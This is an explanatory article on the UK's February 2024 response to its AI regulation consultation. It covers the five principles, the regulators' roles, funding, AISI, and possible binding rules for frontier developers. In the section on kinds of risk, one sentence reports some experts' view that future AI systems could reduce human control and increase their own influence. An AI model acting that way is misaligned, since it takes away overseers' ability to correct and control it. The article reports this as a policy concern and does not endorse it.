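# The UK government's February 2024 response to its AI regulation consultation

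## What did the government propose in 2023, and what did it decide in February 2024?

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) is the UK government's response to a public consultation on how the country should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then led by Michelle Donelan, published it on 6 February 2024. The response kept the main idea of the proposals DSIT had published for comment in March 2023, that existing regulators should govern AI in the UK without a new AI law. It added an argument that the few companies building the most powerful general-purpose models would eventually need binding rules.

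The 2023 white paper (CP 815) and the 2024 response (CP 1019) were both command papers, and neither had the force of law. Leeds University Library's *Government documents and official publications* explains that a command paper originates outside Parliament and is presented to it by ministers. The National Archives' *Types of parliamentary paper* lists replies to consultations among the documents that departments publish in this form, so that MPs and citizens can easily find proposals that might lead to legislation or affect public finances. Parliament's web page *White Papers* defines a white paper as a policy document that sets out the government's proposals for future legislation. Publishing one lets interested groups comment before ministers bring a bill to Parliament, and a consultation formally collects those comments. The 2023 white paper did not quite fit this definition, because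 it proposed no new legislation, at least at first.

### The white paper of March 2023

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) said that British law already applied to much of AI. An algorithm that discriminates may breach the Equality Act 2010, data protection law requires fair processing of personal data, and product safety rules can cover a toy or medical device that contains AI. The government saw the patchwork of laws as the problem. It gave the example of a fictional insurer that wants to set premiums with an algorithm and has to work out how data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law apply. Some risks also fell between regulators' remits, or within several of them.

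The remedy was a set of five principles for each regulator to interpret in its own field:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, with continual checks for new risks.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
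- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: there should be clear lines of responsibility for a system at every stage, from design to use.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able, where appropriate, to challenge an AI decision or outcome that harms them.

The UK government issued these principles as policy, without legal backing. It expected to later introduce a duty on regulators to have regard to them if monitoring showed a need. Because the fifth principle had no legal backing, it would create no new rights or routes to redress under the initial approach, as the white paper stated.

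The government based the principles on what it called a context-based approach. Regulators would look at how AI is used in a given setting rather than at the technology itself. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop would face lighter demands than a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Even in critical infrastructure, a system that spots superficial scratches on machinery might need little oversight. Because it proposed no blanket rules for AI, the government saw no need for a rigid legal definition. It described AI by its adaptivity and autonomy, two traits that create difficulties for regulators. Systems learn patterns from data that people often cannot easily discern, and some make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control.

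The white paper ruled out a dedicated AI regulator, arguing that one would cause confusion and probably conflict with the work of existing regulators. Instead, a central function inside government would monitor risks across the economy, help regulators apply the principles consistently and check whether the framework was working. In her foreword, Donelan warned that "rushing to legislate too early" could place undue burdens on businesses.

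The UK government was especially cautious about foundation models, which are large models, trained on vast amounts of data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. It thought it was too soon to decide who in the supply chain should be legally responsible for harm caused by an AI system. It also feared that putting too much responsibility on foundation model developers would hamper innovation. This part of the policy changed the most over the following year.

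### The consultation

The consultation ran for 12 weeks, from 29 March to 21 June 2023, and included 33 questions, 12 of them with fixed answer options. According to the consultation's official web page, *AI regulation* (2023), the UK government received 409 written responses, and officials engaged 364 people through meetings and workshops. The government's response says that 278 of those 364 took part in 19 roundtables, some on subjects such as public trust and the effects of AI on marginalised communities.

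The reported shares are based on at most 275 submissions, fewer than the headline number suggests. According to the UK government's annex on method, officials discarded 50 duplicates, blanks and pieces of spam, which left 359 submissions. Of these, 84 were emails that did not follow the consultation questions, and officials used them only in the written summaries. The total is lower for any single question because not everyone answered every question. The largest group of respondents came from industry, business, trade unions and trade associations. Several organisations in the creative industries sent identical or very similar texts, mostly about copyright, and officials counted these like all the others. The government cautioned that the sample might not represent public opinion.

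It published no percentages, only rough fractions and words with set meanings. "A majority" and "over half" mean more than 50 per cent, "most" and "nearly all" mean a substantial majority, and "some" means between a tenth and a fifth. Annex C of the response, which goes through the answers question by question, gives these verdicts on the framework as a whole:

| Question | Verdict in Annex C |
|---|---|
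| Would the five principles cover the risks of AI if regulators implemented them effectively? | A majority agreed |
| Are current routes to contest AI-related harms or get redress adequate? | Over half said they are not |
| Would the framework benefit from central delivery of the proposed functions? | Nearly all agreed |
| Are existing regulators best placed to apply the principles? | Nearly all agreed |
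| Would existing legal frameworks allocate responsibility for AI fairly and effectively? | Most disagreed or took neither side |
| Does the approach strike the right balance between innovation, known risks and future-proofing? | Half agreed, over a third disagreed |

The main chapter of the response does not always match Annex C. On redress, it changes the annex's "over half" to "most". On legal responsibility, it reports that a majority disagreed, but the annex reaches "most" only by including people who neither agreed nor disagreed. On the balance with innovation, it reports that "some" respondents disagreed, which the government's key defines as a fifth at most, but the annex puts the share at over a third. The annex is the better guide, and it shows wide support for using existing regulators but much less confidence that the law behind them was sufficient.

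Transparency also had majority support, but the wording of the question makes the result hard to interpret. The government had asked in an annex of the white paper whether making organisations disclose their use of AI would "adequately ensure" transparency. A correction changed this to "improve", a much weaker claim, but DSIT dated the correction 4 July 2023, after the consultation had closed.

### From the consultation to the Bletchley summit

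In the second half of 2023 the government turned much of its attention to frontier AI, its term for models that can perform many kinds of task and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. That autumn DSIT published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*. According to the government's later summary of the paper, capabilities were likely to keep growing as companies trained models with more computation, more data and more efficient algorithms. The paper also described possible future risks from increasingly autonomous systems.

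In a speech on 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, promised not to "rush to regulate". He also said the ultimate goal was an international approach in which governments work with partners to ensure that AI systems are safe before their release. These two aims are hard to combine, because without regulation a government has no power to hold back an unsafe model. For the time being, the government relied on testing by agreement with the companies. Before the UK's upcoming summit, Donelan asked seven frontier AI companies for their safety policies, and all seven published them, according to the response.

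The first international AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It produced the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised the risks of frontier AI and the need to work together on them. Some countries and companies also agreed that governments should take part in testing the next generation of models before and after release.

The UK government described its first challenge at the frontier of AI as "one of knowledge", because officials did not fully understand what the most powerful systems could do. It founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), later renamed the AI Security Institute, to evaluate advanced models, conduct safety research and share information with other governments, companies and the public. AISI is not a regulator. It was also not meant to certify any model as safe, because the government doubted that the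 available techniques could justify such a verdict. If AISI found a dangerous capability, it would raise it with the developer and the rest of government. Leading companies had pledged to give AISI priority access to their systems, but these pledges created no legal right of access.

### The decisions of February 2024

The UK government kept its context-based approach and the five principles unchanged. Many respondents had wanted the principles to mention human rights explicitly, and others had asked for sustainability or data quality. The government declined to add human rights or sustainability, reasoning that regulators must already follow laws that protect both. It considered much of the rest covered by data protection law and the existing principles. It put off creating a legal duty for regulators to have regard to the principles. It also set aside £10 million for regulators' skills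 and tools and announced a steering committee to coordinate their work.

For the time being, the government relied on voluntary commitments from frontier developers. Donelan noted in her foreword that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the UK's approach, which is weak evidence of its merits, since it placed no new legal obligations on them. But the government predicted that the challenges of AI would require "legislative action in every country" once governments understood the risks better, and it made a case for binding requirements on the small number of companies developing highly capable general-purpose AI. It gave no date for a law, saying only that it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

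The response described a failed attempt at voluntary agreement. The Intellectual Property Office had brought copyright holders and AI developers together to draw up a voluntary code on using protected works to train models. The government reported that the group would not be able to agree on a code and that ministers would take over the talks.

### Kinds of risk and kinds of system

The UK government sorted the risks of AI into three categories. Societal harms arise from the ordinary spread of the technology. They include biased decisions on credit or recruitment, surveillance at work, unreliable information online and the entrenchment of a few dominant firms. Misuse risks come from people who use AI to do harm, for example by interfering in elections, committing fraud, carrying out cyberattacks or designing weapons. Autonomy risks, which the 2023 discussion paper had called loss of control,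 include people handing more and more important decisions to AI. Some experts also believe that future systems could actively reduce human control and increase their own influence.

The government devoted 22 numbered paragraphs of the response to societal harms, nine to misuse and two to autonomy, though it denied that its account ranked the risks. The difference partly reflects what existing institutions could do. For discrimination or election interference, officials could cite regulators and Acts of Parliament, but for autonomy they could cite only AISI's tests and possible future obligations on developers.

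Who might face those obligations also depended on the kind of AI system. The response defined highly capable general-purpose AI as foundation models that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. Highly capable narrow AI reaches a similar level within a specific field, such as biology. Agentic AI, or AI agents, can complete long tasks in many steps and may use other software, including narrow models, as tools. The government focused its case for binding rules on general-purpose systems because no single regulator's remit covers them. Narrow systems are more likely to fall within an existing regulator's remit, though the government did not rule out including their developers later.

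These categories can overlap, since an agent may run on a general-purpose model. What the first definition covers also changes as the technology advances. A model that counted as highly capable in February 2024 would no longer match the most advanced models a year or two later, even if its abilities and risks had not changed. The definition suits a policy aimed at the most advanced models, but as a legal test it would need regular updating.

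### The European Union and the United States

*UK Government White Paper on AI*, an unsigned commentary written while the EU's AI Act was still in draft, contrasted the UK's reliance on principles and existing regulators with the EU's plan to legislate across all sectors under rules that depend on a system's risk class. By the time of the UK's response, EU negotiators had reached a political agreement on the Act. It entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. Those on developers of general-purpose models, of a kind the UK government had only made a case for, began to apply in August 2025.

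In October 2023 US President Joe Biden issued an executive order requiring companies developing the most powerful models to report to the federal government on their training and safety tests. The UK government cited these requirements as a sign that countries were beginning to explore binding measures. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

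## How were existing regulators supposed to govern AI, and what was delivered?

The response gave regulators no new powers, so they had to govern AI with the ones they already had. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), for instance, can make manufacturers withdraw an unsafe medical device, including one that uses AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can act against an organisation whose AI system breaks data protection law. The UK government expected each regulator to apply the five principles when using such powers.

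A recruitment tool that wrongly screens out women could interest both the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law. To deal with such overlaps, and with risks that no regulator covered, section 5.1 of the response gave the central function a series of tasks:

1. Track risks. A new team in DSIT, with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law, would monitor AI risks across the economy and record them in a register. Regulators, departments and outside groups could all use it.
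2. Find gaps. Officials would use the register to spot risks that fall across or between regulators' remits. They would also review whether regulators' existing powers were sufficient.
3. Coordinate. A steering committee of officials and key regulators would share knowledge, and government guidance would help regulators interpret the principles in similar ways.
4. Evaluate. The government would choose measures of success, consult on them and change the framework if it was not working.

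The centre could advise regulators but not instruct them. If it found a gap in a regulator's powers, closing that gap would normally take an Act of Parliament. If two regulators gave conflicting guidance, the steering committee could only try to get them to agree.

The government cited regulators' work as evidence that they were already adopting its approach. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had reviewed the market for foundation models, and the ICO had added fairness to its guidance on AI. The government also cited the MHRA's programme on AI in medical devices, but that dates from 2021, so it cannot be credited to the white paper.

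### Where the money went

In the press release *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, the UK government announced "over £100 million" for regulators, research and innovation. Of this, £10 million was for regulators. Nine research hubs working on AI in areas such as healthcare, chemistry and mathematics received £80 million, and a research partnership with the United States received £9 million. Another £2 million went to projects on what responsible AI means in education, policing and the creative industries. These sums total £101 million. The government also listed £19 million from an existing research fund for 21 projects on trustworthy AI.

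About a tenth of the headline figure was for regulation. The government was spending far more on its own expertise, including £100 million it had put into AISI. Its staff working on AI policy and safety had grown from around 20 in February 2023 to over 160 by the end of that year.

The £10 million replaced the white paper's idea of a pooled team of AI experts to help all regulators. Over three quarters of those who answered the consultation question thought a pool would be the most effective way to fill gaps in expertise. The government chose the fund instead after regulators asked for tools and skills specific to their own fields, and for support that respected their independence. Some respondents also argued that in-house expertise should come first. The government intended the fund to help the regulators with the least AI experience in particular.

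These are fair objections to a pool, but the fund did not remove the shortage of technical staff that made pooling attractive. Some regulators had told the government that they struggled to compete with private employers for these staff. With separate teams, they would also compete with one another. The government said it would explore more flexible pay for specialists, which addresses the hiring problem more directly.

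### The duty to have regard

A duty to have regard obliges a public body to consider something when it makes decisions, but it does not dictate the result or add powers. According to Annex C, over half of respondents agreed that such a duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates to apply the principles. Many of its supporters doubted that anyone could enforce the framework without some legal basis.

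Other respondents feared that a rushed duty would disrupt regulation and innovation, and wanted to see first how the principles interacted with existing law. Nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources to carry it out. Many thought targeted measures, such as wider powers to investigate, would work better. The duty is limited without such powers, since a regulator that cannot demand information about an AI system gains little from having to consider transparency.

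The government chose to wait before introducing the duty, arguing that an approach without legislation offered "critical adaptability" while the framework was new. In one paragraph it said it expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, but in the next it promised only to evaluate whether the duty was necessary and effective. Its decision would depend partly on regulators' strategy updates and the review of their powers.

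No government appears to have introduced the duty since. Sunak called a general election three weeks after the updates came out. Labour won, and its government planned a law for the developers of the most powerful models. In January 2025 it told the Commons science committee that existing regulators were best placed to apply the rules to most other uses of AI. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a law firm's summary of that reply, mentions no plan for a duty on regulators.

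### Which promises did the government keep?

| Promise in February 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Strategy updates from 14 bodies by 30 April 2024 | The government listed 13 on 1 May |
| First guidance for regulators on the principles | Published with the response |
| *Introduction to AI assurance*, a guide to checking that AI systems are trustworthy, in spring 2024 | Published on 12 February 2024 |
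| Advice hub run by four regulators, in spring 2024 | Launched that spring |
| Central risk team and register | DSIT set up the team; no sign of a public register |
| Steering committee in spring 2024 | Still a proposal on 1 May; no sign that it became an established body |
| Review of gaps in regulators' powers | No sign of published findings |
| Plan for evaluating the framework, with consultation in spring 2024 | No sign of a published plan |
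| AI Management Essentials, a minimum standard for companies selling AI, by the end of 2024 | Changed into a good-practice resource |
| Transparency standard compulsory for government departments during 2024 | Largely kept, with the rollout still under way in January 2025 |

The government mostly kept its promises of guidance and advice. For example, the CMA, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom ran the advice hub through their existing joint body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. According to Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence UK regulatory outlook May 2024* (2024), the hub offered businesses free informal advice through an online portal. Results were weakest for the register, the review of powers and the evaluation, the parts most likely to show whether the system was working.

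The steering committee had made little progress by the time of the election. The UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024), published on 1 May, still referred to "proposals" for it. Later that month, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) urged the government to let the steering committee give regulators direction where their remits overlapped, while respecting their independence. The MPs also welcomed the review of regulators' powers but noted that the outgoing Parliament had no time left to act on it. They asked the next government to publish the findings and introduce any legislation needed. According to Whittaker's summary of its reply, the new government offered regulators continued funding and support from the new Regulatory Innovation Office but set no date for publishing the review.

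### The regulators' strategy updates

The government asked each regulator to explain what it was doing about the principles, which AI risks it saw in its field, whether its skills and structures matched its needs, and what it planned for the next 12 months. Those asked included the Bank of England, the schools inspectorate Ofsted and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The government's list of updates includes all of them except the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of a government department.

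The results were uneven. Ofcom published its strategic approach about four weeks early, as Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom publishes its strategic approach to AI for 2024/25* (2024) noted, and set out its work so far and its plans. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the ICO planned to publish reports on its dealings with suppliers of AI recruitment tools and to examine AI in its audits of education technology and youth prison services. Mondaq described the work of Ofgem, the energy regulator, as just beginning.

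The largest digital regulators, the CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that they were well placed, in powers and staff, to respond to AI. But Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, said that the Treasury had for years capped Ofcom's budget at a flat cash sum, and that Ofcom would need new resources if ministers wanted it to do more on AI. She also favoured having someone in government look for gaps between regulators.

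The trade association techUK called the updates a "litmus test" of whether the government could deliver its framework. The obvious weakness of this test was that the regulators were assessing themselves. A regulator has reason to appear competent and, when money is available, to stress its needs. An independent review of powers and skills would have helped to check both tendencies.

### Did regulators have enough people and money?

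A few days before the response came out, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report that found some regulators had no dedicated AI staff. It recommended better resources for sector regulators, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024). The government acknowledged in the response that some regulators were less prepared than others, and presented the £10 million as its remedy.

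The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged this sum "clearly insufficient". It calculated that an equal split between the 14 bodies would give each of them about 0.0085 per cent of Microsoft's reported annual turnover in the UK. Microsoft's turnover has little bearing on what regulators need, because supervising the use of AI in schools or power stations does not become more expensive when Microsoft sells more software. The cost of staff is a better measure. An equal share would be about £714,000, enough to employ seven specialists for one year if each costs £100,000 including overheads. The government did not plan an equal split, so some regulators could have received more, leaving less for the others.

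The committee recommended more public money and suggested a levy on industry. How much a levy would help depends on the regulator. The FCA is already funded entirely by fees from the firms it regulates, while the ICO combines fees with a government grant. Ofcom also collects fees, but the government caps its total spending, so extra income would not help unless the Treasury raised the cap.

In January 2025 the government replied that it was committed to giving regulators "the right expertise and resources". Whittaker's summary includes no figure for new funding and no government response on the levy.

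### Transparency and procurement in the public sector

The government had more direct control over its own use of AI. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common format for publishing how and why they use algorithms in decisions. After a pilot, the government promised to make the standard compulsory for departments in 2024 and later to extend it across the wider public sector. The Commons committee wanted it to be compulsory for all public bodies. By January 2025, according to Whittaker, the compulsory rollout covered central departments and around 85 priority arm's-length bodies. The standard remained only a recommendation for the rest of the public sector, including local councils.

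The government could also use procurement to influence companies without a new law. It planned to set a minimum standard for sellers of AI through AI Management Essentials, and to consult on making it compulsory for public contracts. By January 2025, an official description quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon called the scheme "a resource" that would help organisations set a baseline of good practice for AI systems they develop or use. That would help willing companies, but it is much weaker than a requirement for winning contracts.

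Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, has criticised the reliance on procurement because public buyers often lack the skills to set and police requirements for AI. He also argues that they have a conflict of interest, since they are supposed to control a technology they want to use. He favours independent oversight. The government responded to the skills problem with guidance for buyers, including a framework on procuring and using generative AI. This guidance can improve buyers' knowledge but does not remove their conflict of interest.

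### The sector-led system in 2026

Existing regulators still govern most uses of AI in the UK, and their complaints have changed little. On 4 February 2026, the EHRC, ICO and Ofcom gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that all three warned that a disconnected approach could fall behind the technology without stronger coordination and more resources. It also reports that the EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, called resources the greatest hurdle and said the commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35 per cent cut. An equal share of the £10 million would have raised that budget by about 4 per cent for one year.

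Financial regulation shows that the system can still produce results. In mid-2026 the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance. *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (Computer Weekly, 2026) noted that it came after MPs had criticised regulators. But peers still challenged the FCA over whether its remit should cover platforms such as ChatGPT (Hughes, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, 2026). A general-purpose chatbot can answer questions about insurance or savings without being a financial product, which is the kind of gap the central function was supposed to find.

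The Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law on AI as "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. It found that many regulators dealt with some of the harms but no single body coordinated them, and that the resulting gaps would leave some people without redress. This is strong evidence that the coordination planned in 2024 had not worked, regardless of what happened to the steering committee.

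In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, called for new legislation and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. A new regulator could still conflict with existing ones, a risk raised in the white paper, and would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists. Unlike the central function, however, it would have its own legal mandate, independent of any one department's priorities. The government has since abolished DSIT, the department that housed the central function.

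## Why did the response say a few developers might need binding rules, and what would the rules have been?

In section 5.2 of the response, the UK government argued that existing regulators might not be able to control the risks of highly capable general-purpose AI, because they had little power over the companies that build it. Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals ‘binding’ safety requirements* (2024) reported that the government was recognising for the first time that voluntary safety commitments might not be enough. The government described the possible binding rules only in outline.

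### The argument for binding rules

The UK government still thought the context-based approach was right for the large majority of AI systems. But many products in different sectors can rely on the same general-purpose model, and a flaw in the model can cause harm in all of them. For example, if a health service and a recruitment service both rely on a model with a hidden bias, both may discriminate.

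No single regulator's remit covers such a model. Its developer may offer it directly to the public while other companies build it into products that fall under many regulators. Some regulators can already act against developers, but the government found that many struggle to enforce existing rules on the companies that design and train the most powerful models. The law more often applies to the organisations that deploy AI, and they may be unable to find or fix a fault in a model another company made.

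The government also held that legal responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to reduce the risk. It concluded that developers of highly capable general-purpose AI could do a lot to reduce risk but had few legal obligations to. Voluntary commitments partly filled this gap, but the government warned that companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems and that their commercial incentives might not always match the public good. Voluntary arrangements would also become much harder to manage if more companies built such systems.

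The weakest step is the claim about who can best reduce the risk, because the answer depends on the risk. Some respondents thought developers were best placed, while others said developers know little about how customers will use their models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that developers can change a model's training data or teach it to refuse harmful requests. Customers can do neither, which is a good argument for making developers responsible for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to design a weapon. The argument is less convincing when the harm comes from the setting, as when a clinic uses a general chatbot for diagnoses that its developer never tested.

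Ritchie and colleagues point out that many industries have rules at several stages, in reply to the common objection that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology alone. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and doctors must still prescribe it properly. The government's proposal followed the same pattern, since existing regulators would have continued to supervise the uses of AI.

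### The biased recruitment tool

The UK government illustrated the problem with a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd. The firm buys a ready-made recruitment tool from a UK company called Quantum Talent Technologies, and the tool shortlists candidates from their application forms. It rejects a Ms Smith, who is clearly suitable for the job. She gets no satisfactory explanation and files a discrimination claim. An investigation finds that the tool discriminates. Quantum built it on a powerful foundation model that a company outside the UK had trained on biased employment records.

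Three companies contributed to the harm, but Count Your Pennies would probably be held liable, because the law often places liability on the last company in the chain. Quantum could be liable under equality law if it had acted as Count Your Pennies' agent or had agreed in a contract to follow that law. A negligence claim could succeed against a company further up the chain if that company had breached a duty of care and caused foreseeable damage. The ICO could also take action over unfair use of Ms Smith's personal data, but probably against Count Your Pennies. The developer of the model would be the hardest to hold liable, since some UK laws apply only to companies based in the UK.

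The government concluded from this that the companies most able to prevent the harm have little legal reason to do so, and that firms like Count Your Pennies may avoid AI if they have to answer for other companies' mistakes.

The example shows a gap in liability, but binding rules for the most capable models would be an odd way to close it. Less capable models can also be biased. If Quantum had used a smaller, older model, Ms Smith could have suffered the same discrimination and the new rules would not have applied. Quantum could also have tested its tool by comparing results for different groups of applicants, without help from the model's developer. Ritchie and colleagues recommend updating anti-discrimination law to clarify who is liable when an algorithm helps to make a decision. That would address the case more directly, whatever the size of the model.

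Foreign developers are a problem for either solution. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK government response to AI regulation white paper consultation* that the UK lacked sovereign control over the big AI companies, most of which are in the United States or China. The government said it would consider whether binding rules needed to apply outside the UK.

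### Which models would the rules have covered?

The UK government wanted "dynamic thresholds" that it could change quickly as AI advanced. Its early analysis suggested combining compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, with capability benchmarking, which means testing what a model can do in areas where high ability could bring high risk. The government thought the two measures together could predict capabilities reasonably well, at least for now, though it might need a range of thresholds.

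The response gave no figure for compute, and it did not specify what benchmark score would count as high or who would update the thresholds. The law firm Cooley noted that it left unclear which systems counted as highly capable. At the time, the US executive order used a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) for its reporting requirements, and the EU was adopting a threshold of 10²⁵ for general-purpose models that might pose systemic risks.

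How a law combines the measures affects which models it covers. Suppose the UK had chosen a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a pass mark on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Model A takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, mostly on video, and fails the test. Model B takes only 4 × 10²⁵, but its developer has added a large collection of biology papers to the training data, and it passes easily. A law that applied only to models exceeding both thresholds would cover neither, missing the more worrying Model B. If exceeding either one were enough, the law would cover both, including Model A, which may pose little risk of this kind. The government left this choice open, asking what a "compound threshold" would look like.

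The two measures can also diverge in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI used less computation in the final training run of GPT-5 than in that of GPT-4.5. The company had concentrated on post-training, the further training after a model's initial training on a large body of data. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more computation than GPT-4.5 if the total includes experiments. A legal threshold would therefore have to specify which computation counts.

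Half of the respondents to the consultation had considered compute an inadequate proxy for deciding which requirements a model should meet, and many of them expected any threshold to go out of date quickly. Nearly half somewhat agreed that measuring compute would be useful, for example alongside other measures. These views are compatible, since an imperfect measure can still help officials decide which models to examine first.

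The response accepted that compute was imperfect and said the government would base requirements on capabilities and their risks wherever possible. It said some controls might have to be in place before anyone knew what a model could do, and that these might call for "limited and careful use of proxies". This is a strong reason to keep compute in the system, because a developer can estimate it before training starts but can't test a model until at least some training has been done.

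Later work has mostly supported using compute alongside other measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute and that outsiders, such as the operators of computing facilities, may be able to verify it. However, better algorithms can make a threshold outdated, compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model, and developers are shifting computation from training to running finished models. The report advises against using training compute alone. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds a clear lack of agreement among researchers, some of whom reject compute thresholds altogether, and suggests that combining compute with test results may work better than using either alone.

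Ritchie and colleagues suggest a threshold that adjusts automatically. The rules could cover every model that used at least a tenth of the highest compute used for any model at the time. Parliament would not have to keep changing the number, but older models could stop being covered, as they could under the government's own definition of highly capable AI.

### What might developers have had to do?

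The UK government said that new obligations would make developers follow the white paper's principles. It gave three kinds of example:

- Transparency, for instance about the data used to train a model.
- Risk management, accountability and corporate governance.
- Action against possible harms, such as misuse or unfair bias, before or after training.

Elsewhere in the response, the government said it was also exploring respondents' suggestions, including licences for models and permits to put them on the market. A permit system would be much stricter than a transparency duty, which a company could meet by publishing a document, because it would let a regulator keep the company's product off the market. Industry participants at the government's roundtables disagreed about whether licensing would encourage responsible innovation or concentrate power in a few established companies.

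Ritchie and colleagues later proposed more specific requirements. Companies would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft, and share relevant information with regulators, other developers and users. The law would set these goals without prescribing how to reach them, and an independent regulator would enforce them. AISI would remain a separate source of expertise, partly because some people feared that companies would cooperate with it less if it became a regulator.

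#### Open release

Some developers release a model openly, so that anyone can download, run and change it. The UK government said open release had, overall, been good for innovation, transparency and accountability, but could increase the risk of misuse. It believed developers should thoroughly assess all powerful and potentially dangerous systems before release, including those they plan to release openly. The results could then influence how developers release these systems.

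Testing before release matters more for open models because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies. But rules could harm the smaller developers who depend on openness. Some roundtable participants warned that making open-source developers responsible for every later use would severely limit innovation, because developers could not foresee all these uses. The government did not decide between these concerns. It asked whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on open release and what the negative consequences would be.

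#### Pausing development

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In its 2024 response, the UK government neither endorsed nor ruled out a power to pause development. It wanted wider agreement on whether a pause could ever be right, and asked at what stage one might become necessary.

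Such a power would depend heavily on the choice of threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for using compute as the trigger, because tests for dangerous capabilities cannot find types of failure that nobody has thought to look for. Regulators could still use test results to adjust the compute threshold over time. But a compute threshold could cover a harmless project, and that mistake would do much more harm if the project had to pause than if it only had to report.

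#### The government's open questions

The questions about open release and pauses were among ten sets of questions in Box 5 of the response. The government also asked which risks the rules should address, which new powers regulators would need and how to enforce the rules. It raised possible changes to civil and criminal liability, and asked whether companies should have to consider risks to "society or humanity at large" in their corporate governance. It also asked whether regulators also found it hard to reach other companies in the supply chain. The response had mentioned cloud hosting and data providers as possible examples.

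Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson thought these were good questions but that most would never have complete answers. In *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, a commentary for the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, they asked the government to say which questions it needed answered before it could commit to a law, and what a good enough answer would be. This is a fair criticism, since officials normally work out many such details while drafting a bill.

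### When would the government have legislated?

In January 2024, Verdict (2024) reported that the government would publish "tests" for tighter AI legislation, and that companies could trigger such legislation by failing to recognise and publish the risks of their technology. When asked in Parliament how it would set the criteria, the government named none and pointed to AISI's research and the forthcoming response, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.

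Paragraph 76 of the response contained five conditions. The UK government would consider binding measures only if:

1. existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
2. it had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
3. it was not confident enough that all relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
4. existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively;
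5. it was confident that binding measures would significantly reduce risk without unduly harming innovation or competition.

By its own account, the government was already close to meeting the condition on existing legal powers, because it had found that many regulators struggled to enforce the law against developers in a way that reduced the risks. The condition on voluntary measures also looks easy to meet. It refers to all relevant parties, so serious doubts about one important company would be enough.

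It would be harder to show that existing safeguards were inadequate. The government needed to know what the models could do and how well the companies' protections worked, but AISI could test models only with the developers' agreement. Without a legal right to access, the government might therefore lack the evidence it needed to justify a law. An outright refusal would at least have been evidence that voluntary measures were failing. Limited or late access would be harder to interpret, since officials might not know what they had missed.

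Voluntary access produced a good deal of information. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that AISI had tested models from companies including OpenAI without any statutory powers. AISI wanted to work with more companies, which legislation would have made easier. It says its tests give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene", but that it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. Outsiders would therefore have struggled to check whether the conditions were met.

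The condition on innovation and competition required the government to predict the effects of rules that no one had tried in the UK. It could have waited for evidence from the EU, but that would have meant letting other governments act first. The conditions also had no deadlines or measurable limits. Whittlestone and colleagues called them "extremely broadly defined" and said this left the government with no clear target.

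They proposed that the government get better evidence, without waiting for a complete AI law, by first giving AISI a legal right of access to models and making companies report large training runs and their risk assessments. The government could perhaps do some of this under existing legislation or through secondary legislation, which ministers make using powers an Act of Parliament has already given them. This would have addressed the access problem directly and left the harder questions about licensing and liability for later.

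### Was the government right to wait?

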